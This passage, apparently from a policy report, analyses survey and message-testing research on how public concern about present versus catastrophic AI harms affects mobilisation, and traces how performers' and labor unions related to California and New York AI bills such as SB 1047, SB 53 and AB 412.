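Reading about existential threats made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of its range. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly.

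The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which falls just short of significance after the adjustment. The distraction argument would predict such a fall, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the reported P value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for Study 3, which is consistent with a small decline but not with one as large as Study 2's. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

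In every group, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they were imagining human extinction. Perhaps many treated "existential risk" as a vague label for something bad, or don't use a ten-point scale to compare harms as different in size as one lost job and everyone's death.

The experiments measured opinions minutes after people read five short texts. Survey respondents can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, but the critics' complaint was mainly about legislators, funders and newspapers, who have to divide limited time and money between them. Hoes makes a suitably limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

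### The reverse question is still open

These experiments tested whether messages about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. Advocates who fear that campaigns about chatbots will use up the public's attention need to know the reverse, whether messages about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe, but no published article appears to report a test of this. The results therefore don't show whether campaigns on present harms help or hurt the case for frontier oversight, though they are often cited in arguments about it.

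The effect may not be the same in both directions. Participants began with strong concern about immediate harms, which may have been hard to reduce. Their belief in existential risk was weaker and shifted after a few headlines, so it might also fall more easily. Alternatively, a story about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide might make all AI seem more dangerous and raise both concerns.

Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help test whether reading about immediate AI dangers changes how people rate existential risk. One group in their research read only headlines about immediate dangers and was asked about existential risk. A chart in their article shows this group's ratings beside the control group's in the third experiment, but the article does not report whether the two differ significantly. The headlines were about AI's effects on society in general, so even a full analysis would provide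 little evidence about the effect of one bereaved family's testimony.

### Choosing between messages

A group trying to pass a law needs people who are not only concerned but also willing to write to a legislator or attend a hearing. Research on this willingness to act is newer than research on concern and more closely tied to campaigners.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message three or four times on average.

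This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. A theme scores around zero if people pick its messages as most and least persuasive about equally often. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

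Results varied less among the messages about children than within any other theme, so their phrasing seemed to matter little. By contrast, one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled that theme's average down from about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's ranking.

Respondents over 65 with adult children reacted most strongly to messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 reacted most strongly to messages about inequality. Existential risk ranked fifth or last of the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

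Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the extinction messages did worse than others in the message test. First, people push away reminders of their own death. Second, they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Third, they engage less with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. All three ideas come from established psychology, but the message test did not examine any of them.

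More importantly, respondents only chose between sentences, although the researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Their focus groups suggest that preferring a message may not lead to action. People cared a great deal about jobs, yet rarely connected their own job to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Social Change Lab's trial

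Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tried to measure more directly how willing people are to act. Its randomized trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, compared 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. According to the group's own account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

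Secondhand summaries report index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the other arguments against the most successful one. The scores are therefore safest to read as a ranking. If they were scaled this way, the 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and it means that the extinction argument had about a seventh of the top argument's effect only if zero on the index stands for no effect.

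The same summaries report that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure is useful because it records an action, but it covers the whole sample, so it does not show which argument produced the signatures. If the groups were of similar size and each person read one argument, roughly 300 people read each. With a quarter of people signing, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Small differences in the middle of the ranking may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom is less likely to be.

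Social Change Lab also found that willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety. This doesn't show that making an audience angry will produce activists, because the group randomized the arguments but not the emotions, and people already inclined to protest may be quicker to anger.

The organization's funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists as a possible failure that messages might work in an experiment but not in the world. It also names the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder. According to Waging Nonviolence, campaigns about data centers and AI have received over a third of that fund's grants for 2026. Random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor's preferences to bias the comparison itself, but it doesn't control for how well each of the 11 arguments was written, so a well-written page about water and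 electricity may beat a clumsy one about superintelligence.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 Britons |
| Task | Pick the most and least compelling of four messages | Read an argument, then report willingness to act; chance to sign a petition |
| Top theme | Jobs | Environmental harm |
| Jobs | First of six themes | Well below environmental harm |
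| Children | Second of six | No separate argument about children; harm to relationships ranked low |
| Extinction | Last | Last |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental messages, so their study can't show whether messages about jobs do better or worse than those. Their respondents also compared messages side by side, which favors whichever issue seems most important, whereas people who read a single argument may ask what they could do about the problem. Unions and parents' groups can conclude that jobs and children hold people's attention, but only the evidence on jobs includes a test of willingness to act, and the result was middling.

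### Why data centers draw crowds

Events outside the laboratory fit the environmental result. Waging Nonviolence reports that 71% of Americans in a 2026 Gallup survey opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centers. Seattle residents sent more than 96,000 emails to their city council before it adopted a moratorium. OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) describes a report that found 268 local opposition groups on Facebook and said more than 360,000 Americans had mobilized, though campaigning organizations published that report.

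Environmental concern can't fully explain why people fill town halls to oppose data centers. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 poll from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute, found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about those impacts. But similar shares of people worry about jobs without filling town halls. A data center also gives people meetings to attend, because it needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit. Elected officials can refuse these, so neighbors can block a project within months.

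No official holds a hearing under SB 53 on whether to approve a frontier model. Frontier advocates may find it hard to mobilize people partly because the law gives the public no decision to contest. Giving officials the power to block a release would create such a decision.

Residents of the Dutch town of Zeewolde objected to a large data center that Meta planned there, but the town council approved it in December 2021. Within months the national government had imposed a moratorium on new facilities of that size. Meta dropped the project by July 2022, and the country later confined the largest data centers to two sites. The local grievance did lead to national law, but that law regulates buildings and electricity and places no duty on AI model developers.

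### Extinction is not the only catastrophe

Extinction messages ranked last in both message tests, but that result doesn't extend to all messages about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested existential risk separately from weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons messages did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Help with such weapons is one of the dangers that SB 53 covers, so advocates of similar laws can warn of a catastrophe without talking about human extinction.

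Vividness may matter as much as the size of the disaster. In another message test, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling text was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was a hypothetical about the future, while the texts it beat came from real news reports. Harms that haven't happened yet may therefore also move people when the message describes an identifiable victim.

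Hearing extinction arguments at a single event can also persuade people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event of about an hour, where Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk and a moderator raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

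The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought was expected. Still, the result suggests that format is part of why the extinction argument has trouble persuading the wider public. Five headlines or one sentence can't persuade people the way a long conversation can, and campaigns usually have only a headline. The survey also measured only beliefs, and no one was asked to join a group, call a senator or give money.

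### Widespread concern, low priority

Opinion polls show high and rising concern about AI. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) summarizes a series of nationally representative American surveys, the most useful polls for comparing present and future harms. Between 2021 and 2026, Americans became more worried about harm from AI to themselves, to other people in the United States and to future people. This is weak evidence that worry about present victims does not routinely displace worry about future ones. If it did, the measures should have diverged, but five years of news about AI could have raised both kinds of worry despite some competition between them.

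British opinion has moved in the same direction, but more slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The college's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created.

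The Seismic Foundation's surveys show why figures on public concern about AI can mislead. In June 2025 it questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 60% were concerned that AI would disrupt relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey predated news of the teenager Adam Raine's suicide and the lawsuit that followed. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

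Some advocates also cite Seismic as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, report that this concern has held steady at around 60% in several polls, including Seismic's. Differences in question wording may explain the gap, but until someone reconciles the figures, neither is a good basis for saying that extinction campaigns have backfired.

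People can be concerned about an issue without basing their vote on it. Political scientists use "salience" for the weight people give an issue compared with others. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when salience is low, organized interests and officials usually settle policy among themselves. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in November 2026, similarly argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue was not yet extremely important to them.

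Campaigns don't need to persuade everyone, however. A message that fails on average could still recruit a committed minority, and averages across a whole sample would not show this. Seismic sorted its respondents by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and society, and identified five groups that combined particular worries about AI with a habit of civic action. Two of these, which it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", also vote at high rates.

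### What a petition signature shows

A signature is better evidence than a stated intention because the signer puts a real name to a real demand. In a randomized trial, a difference between groups in the number of signatures shows that one argument led more people to sign than another did.

In the experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with an AI model and could then sign a petition in a pop-up window, which required only a name and an email address. One of the two studies added more demanding acts, evidently because the researchers did not think a signature was enough. Participants could donate part of their payment, or repeat a dull clicking task that earned the campaign three pence a click, up to £3. They could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities.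 This option helps to separate commitment to the cause from a general wish to do good.

No comparable test has ranked AI's harms by what people would give up to reduce them. Someone who signs after reading about data centers may forget the issue within a week or go on to start a local group. The signature doesn't show which is more likely, how the signer will vote, or whether they would hold out when a company offers a compromise.

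Signatures in Social Change Lab's trial also show support only for what the petition asked for, which was AI regulation. That could mean labels on deepfakes, limits on data centers or inspections of frontier developers. A legislator could satisfy many signers without imposing any duty on the companies that train the most capable models.

### Support for frontier oversight

Polls have the same ambiguity. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a British survey in which 89% of people considered independent regulation of AI important. An independent regulator might examine frontier models, or it might deal only with chatbots and software used in hiring. In the Sentience Institute's 2026 results, 69% of Americans supported a ban on creating sentient AI, meaning AI capable of feeling. Such a ban would be drastic, but it would not cover an extremely dangerous system that wasn't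 sentient.

In a July 2023 YouGov poll recounted by Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement. Neither group had to give anything up by agreeing, and the statement names no law. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey, prohibiting superintelligence had almost as much support as protecting children from manipulative AI. Americans evidently don't see these two policies as competing when a poll offers both.

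One hint that a present harm can raise interest in regulation comes from search data. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. This fits the theory of focusing events, but people searching for "AI regulation" that month may have wanted to know how to keep chatbots away from their children.

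In a fairly simple experiment that would help most, some people would read about a chatbot death, others would read the same story with an explanation of what it implies about companies' control of their models, and others would read nothing. All of them would then choose between a bill on chatbots for minors and a bill on frontier developers, and could write to a legislator about either. Hoes and Gilardi's second study did part of this, since it asked about support for AI governance and included a group that had read only about immediate dangers. But people's general support for governance is a poor guide to which of two bills they would choose.

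## Why have performers and other creative workers backed frontier safety laws?

In September 2024, performers asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign two bills that would give them more control over copies of their voices and faces. They also asked him to sign SB 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes and offered performers no special protection. Newsom signed the first two bills and vetoed SB 1047. This was an early test of whether a group focused on present AI harms would use its influence to support frontier oversight, and of how much that influence could achieve.

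### Copies and training data

A studio can use recordings of an actor to produce new performances without hiring the actor, and a developer can train a model on the life's work of an illustrator without asking. Performers focus mostly on digital replicas, while writers and visual artists want developers to disclose which works they trained on, so that the owners can negotiate a license or sue.

Performers first won protection from AI through their union contract. AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending the 118-day actors' strike of 2023. Studios agreed to get performers' informed consent before creating digital replicas of them, and to pay for using the replicas. But a union contract covers only the companies and jobs under it, so the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also pursued state laws.

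AB 2602 targets contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done. It blocks such a clause if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a replica of a dead performer, and removes older exemptions for film and television. Newsom signed both bills at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters. AB 2602 had passed the state Senate by 37 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

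The federal NO FAKES Act would go further. The version senators introduced in April 2025 would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Heirs could keep that right for up to 70 years after the person's death. A living adult could license it for no more than ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. The bill includes exceptions for news reporting, documentaries, satire and parody.

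That text would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas. A general-purpose frontier model would rarely fit that description, so the act would do little to restrict how developers train or release one. That could also make it a bargaining chip in negotiations over federal AI law.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 was much stricter than its successor, SB 53. It covered models that developers trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the bill set duties at several stages:

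- **Before training**, a developer needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole model down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
- **Before release**, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm or materially help someone else cause it. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- **Afterwards**, an outside auditor would check that the developer had complied.

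A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would issue guidance and update the definition of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection.

If a violation led to deaths, injuries, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum for a first offense would be $10 million.

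None of these provisions dealt with replicas, copyright or jobs in entertainment.

### From stolen likenesses to bioweapons

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, as did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published all three letters. SAG-AFTRA's letter described the bill's requirement that developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had already suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step".

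This is a weak argument about biological weapons, because a fake pornographic video isn't evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen. But performers could credibly describe how companies behave. Firms had released tools that people could foreseeably misuse, and the victims had to deal with the results. That experience is a good reason to doubt that voluntary commitments are enough, whatever the danger.

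Other supporters had similar reasons. The president of the National Organization for Women saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. The National Association of Voice Actors asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Supporters didn't need to agree about the danger. In a video urging Newsom to sign the bill, the comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He backed the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board who had helped negotiate the end of the strike, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine".

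SB 1047 was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had backed that did not directly concern its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills at the time, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

### "About protecting everyone"

On September 24, about a week after Newsom signed the replica bills, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures released a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 too. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) lists signatories including Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal, as well as SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. Twelve members of the union's national board also signed.

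The signatories thanked Newsom for protecting artists, but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They did not claim technical knowledge, and instead cited a statement in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons.

The claim to speak for everyone is hard to take literally. Many signatories were rich and famous Californians with a personal connection to the governor, and they appealed to it in writing, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." J.J. Abrams had donated $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Union leaders' signatures broadened the letter's base, though they don't show how many SAG-AFTRA members had an opinion about frontier models.

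The campaign may not have been entirely spontaneous. Supporters of the bill were recruiting creators and influencers that month, and offered them talking points and draft scripts. But a person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter. The timing also suggests that their support was sincere. They asked for more after Newsom had signed the replica bills, when a group that cared only about replicas could have stopped. They also took some risk by publicly pressing a governor who had just done them a favor.

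### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

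He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. At a technology conference earlier that month, he had described a choice between "demonstrable" and "hypothetical" risks and said he could not solve for everything.

Some of the celebrity supporters felt that "Newsom has played them", according to the same person in contact with them. They suspected that he signed the replica bills with great publicity so that people would think he had dealt with all the AI bills they cared about. Others still trusted him, and nothing published proves such a plan. But his veto message fits the worry about substitution, since he used his record on present harms to help justify rejecting a frontier bill. He also convened the expert group whose report led to SB 53, which he signed in 2025, so the substitution was not permanent.

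In their TIME article *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt explained the veto with the phrase "Follow the money." Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, and investors had lobbied hard against it. The replica bills mostly affected producers, and the major studios had already accepted similar terms to end the strike.

The 2024 bills fit both explanations. Lawmakers may find it easier to act on harms that have already happened to people they can name, or they may find it easier to pass laws that cost AI developers little. AB 412, the bill on training data, helps distinguish between them.

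### AB 412: a present harm that did not become law

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced AB 412 in March 2025. SAG-AFTRA sponsored it with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. Under the June 2026 version, a copyright owner could ask a developer whether it had trained a model on particular works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped or slightly altered copies, and send the owner a list. An owner who got no answer could sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages, and each further day of delay would count as another violation.

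The case for the bill, as set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), is that artists who suspect copying have to sue to find out, because AB 2013 requires developers to publish only a high-level summary of their training data. To win, an artist must have direct evidence of copying or show that the developer had access to the original. Similarity between two pictures isn't enough, because copyright law allows someone to create a similar work independently. Well-known artists can sometimes show access by pointing out that their work is widely available, but an obscure illustrator can't, and usually can't afford the lawsuit either.

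Opponents of AB 412 argued that developers could not reliably match everything in their data to registered owners, and that daily penalties would punish honest mistakes. They included defenders of open access as well as technology companies. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) called the bill a threat to small developers and welcomed a delay that turned it into a two-year bill. A year later, in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued that compliance was still practically impossible.

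Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill repeatedly. It passed the Assembly by 45 to 16 and won two committee votes there by larger margins, but on August 13, 2026, a Senate committee held it "under submission", according to CalMatters' *AB 412*. The committee thereby declined to send it on for a vote, which effectively killed it for the session. The legislature passed many other AI bills that summer, and by mid-September Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

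| California bill | Main requirement | Who would bear most of the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Consent for digital replicas | Producers and other users of replicas | Signed |
| AB 2013 (2024) | Published summaries of training data | AI developers, but lightly | Signed |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety measures, outside audits, limits on release | Frontier developers | Vetoed |
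| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports | Frontier developers, but lightly | Signed |
| AB 412 (2025–26) | Answers to individual copyright owners | AI developers | Held in committee |

The cost to developers fits the bills' outcomes better than a preference among lawmakers for addressing known harms over hypothetical ones, which would have favored AB 412 over SB 53. However, five or six bills are too few to establish a rule. AB 412 also faced particular difficulties, including the argument that federal copyright law preempts it, and SB 53 benefited from the work of the governor's experts. Still, performers and frontier advocates seem to have run into the same obstacle when they asked for expensive duties on AI developers.

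### Less visible support after 2024

After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt promised that supporters would "fight in greater numbers" next time. Their article shows how concern can widen, moving from the threat to actors' livelihoods to job losses in other industries and then to catastrophic risks, which they found even more alarming.

SB 53, the next bill, drew much less attention from Hollywood. No performers' or writers' organization appears on the official list of its supporters from September 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes eight people praising the bill after it passed, none of whom spoke for the entertainment industry. California's labor federation supported the bill. SAG-AFTRA had an indirect link to the coalition because it belongs to the AFL-CIO, but this was much less involvement than in the 2024 campaign.

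This has innocent explanations. SB 53 was modest, its author had designed it around the governor's expert report, and it needed celebrity support less than SB 1047 had. SAG-AFTRA was also busy with its own bills. In October 2025, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported that the union had thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses. The union's president by then was Sean Astin, who a year earlier had sent Newsom a detailed personal letter supporting SB 1047. Gordon-Levitt had turned to children's safety, and TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as ‘Too Scared’* reported that he was attacking Newsom for vetoing a bill on chatbots.

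New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acted in a similar order to Newsom. In December 2025 she signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had prominently supported, one on AI-generated performers in advertisements and one on replicas of dead people. About a week later she signed the RAISE Act, a frontier law, after negotiating much lower penalties than the legislature had approved. SAG-AFTRA's role in the RAISE Act, if it had one, was far less visible.

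The union took a bolder position on superintelligence than on any state bill when it endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a prohibition. Individual artists, including Gordon-Levitt, had already signed a similar statement from the Future of Life Institute. These endorsements are statements of position, as is the letter against federal preemption that the Writers Guild of America West signed with Encode. SB 1047 remains the clearest case of performers organizing to pressure a politician who had to decide on a frontier bill.

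### What a license does not settle

A developer can settle a copyright claim by paying. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to create a $1.5 billion fund for the authors instead of going to trial, with expected payments of around $3,000 each. In May 2026, the judge was still asking for more information about the settlement's terms.

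The settlement is more than twenty times the estimated $63 million cost of training GPT-4, a figure cited by the California Senate committee. But it compensates authors for past copying and does not limit what Anthropic's next model can do or require anyone to test it.

AB 412 had the same limitation by design. It exempted models trained only on licensed works, works the developer owned or free public datasets. A developer could have met those conditions with a model that was very good at helping people build weapons. According to CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan assured colleagues that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained". The Concept Art Association recommended it to developers as a chance to "make a contract or deal" with artists. Such a deal may fully satisfy an illustrator, but it leaves the model as dangerous as before and deprives people worried about catastrophic risk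 of a possible ally. Britain's dispute over copyright and AI has involved some of the same tension.

Frontier advocates have not done much for artists on this issue either. Of the more than 50 organizations that supported SB 53, only three are also listed as supporters of AB 412: the state labor federation, TechEquity Action and Transparency Coalition.ai. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute are not listed. That doesn't mean they opposed the bill, and a small group has good reasons to stay out of copyright law. But artists who helped with SB 1047 could reasonably have expected some help in return. Anthropic's public support for SB 53 makes the relationship more awkward, because authors sued the company for piracy.

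Business groups were far more consistent. All nine that opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it also opposed AB 412.

Both causes could still benefit from a law requiring developers to keep searchable records of their training data. A developer that can search its data for an illustrator's drawings could probably also search it for dangerous material on pathogens, which would help an inspector judge what a model might have learned. SB 53 does not require such records.

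## Where do labor unions and frontier-safety groups agree and disagree?

Unions outside entertainment represent nurses, drivers, teachers, ironworkers and many other workers, so they can bring far more members into AI politics than performers' unions can. They have put most of their effort into rules for employers. A few have also supported frontier bills, but these bills mostly require no sacrifice from their members.

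### What unions want

Labor leaders often compare AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which many of them blame for the loss of manufacturing jobs to Mexico. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said AI must not become "our next NAFTA". The comparison helps explain their demands, because they don't reject the technology but expect companies to keep the gains and workers to bear the losses unless a contract or law prevents it.

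Besides bargaining, human review and notice of job cuts, the AFL-CIO wants employers to test AI systems before and during use and to get workers' consent before collecting data about them. It wants workers to be free to overrule an AI system in life-or-death situations without retaliation. It also wants to stop employers from using AI against organizing, such as with systems that alert managers when somebody says "union". An AFL-CIO task force launched in 2025 campaigns for "strong AI safety policy" in the states, but the federation's principles do not mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

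In California, individual unions have sought laws for their own members. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the bills that Governor Newsom signed that September:

- The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals.
- Faculty and teachers' unions sponsored SB 928, which forbids the state university system to replace faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people.
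- The Teamsters, best known for representing truck drivers, co-sponsored three bills with the federation. Two limit workplace surveillance, and the third, SB 947, limits automated firing.

Another new law, SB 951, requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they already had to give of mass layoffs if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An earlier version would also have required employers to tell the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The federation's summary of the final law mentions a state study of AI's effects on hiring but not this requirement. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported that the governor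 had passed over several other labor-backed AI bills when he announced the signings.

The New York State AFL-CIO, a labor federation, wants a live operator in control of every motor vehicle. Its *Protecting Workers from the Negative Job Impact of Artificial Intelligence* also supports a bill that would tax companies that replaced at least 15 workers with AI 2% of their income, partly to fund retraining. In May 2026 the federation's president promoted a bill that would require employers with 50 or more workers to report publicly each year how AI affects their workforce, according to the federation's *Legislative Alert* (2026).

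### Which unions have backed frontier bills?

The official lists of supporters for California's two frontier bills include three labor organizations outside entertainment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compiled both lists, for SB 1047 in mid-2024 and for SB 53 in September 2025.

| Organization | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Supported | Supported |
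| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Supported |
| District Council of Iron Workers | Not listed | Supported |
| National AFL-CIO | Not listed | Not listed |
| Teamsters | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nurses' unions | Not listed | Not listed |
| Teachers' unions | Not listed | Not listed |

No union appears among the opponents of either bill, but the lists are incomplete, since SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 after the first one came out. An earlier analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned support for that bill from "labor organizations", in the plural. The state federation speaks for many unions, but its support doesn't show what each of them thinks about frontier models.

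The state federation and the ironworkers' council also signed a joint letter for SB 53, published by Encode (2025), alongside groups such as Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory. The letter cited the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and did not mention jobs. The unions were therefore willing to endorse a case about catastrophic risk that did not depend on labor concerns. SB 53 would also give unions three seats on a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but this was a small reward because the state still had to fund CalCompute.

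There is no union position on New York's RAISE Act in two places where one might be expected. The New York State AFL-CIO does not list the act among its AI policy positions, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) mentions no union. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the bill, gave parents the credit.

Yet the state federation backed Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two authors, when he ran for Congress. The New York State AFL-CIO (2026) called him "the union movement's clear choice" and praised his legislation on the harms of AI. It also attacked the rich donors funding super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited money) to block AI rules. The endorsement rested on his whole record, but union volunteers who campaigned for Bores were helping someone who had written a frontier law, whatever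 their reasons. This kind of help doesn't appear in lists of a bill's supporters.

Unions have been more willing to act together against federal bills that would block state AI laws. The AFL-CIO and 29 national unions opposed the 2025 moratorium (Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*). SEIU signed a letter against a later bill (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026).

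### "No Robo Bosses" and SB 53

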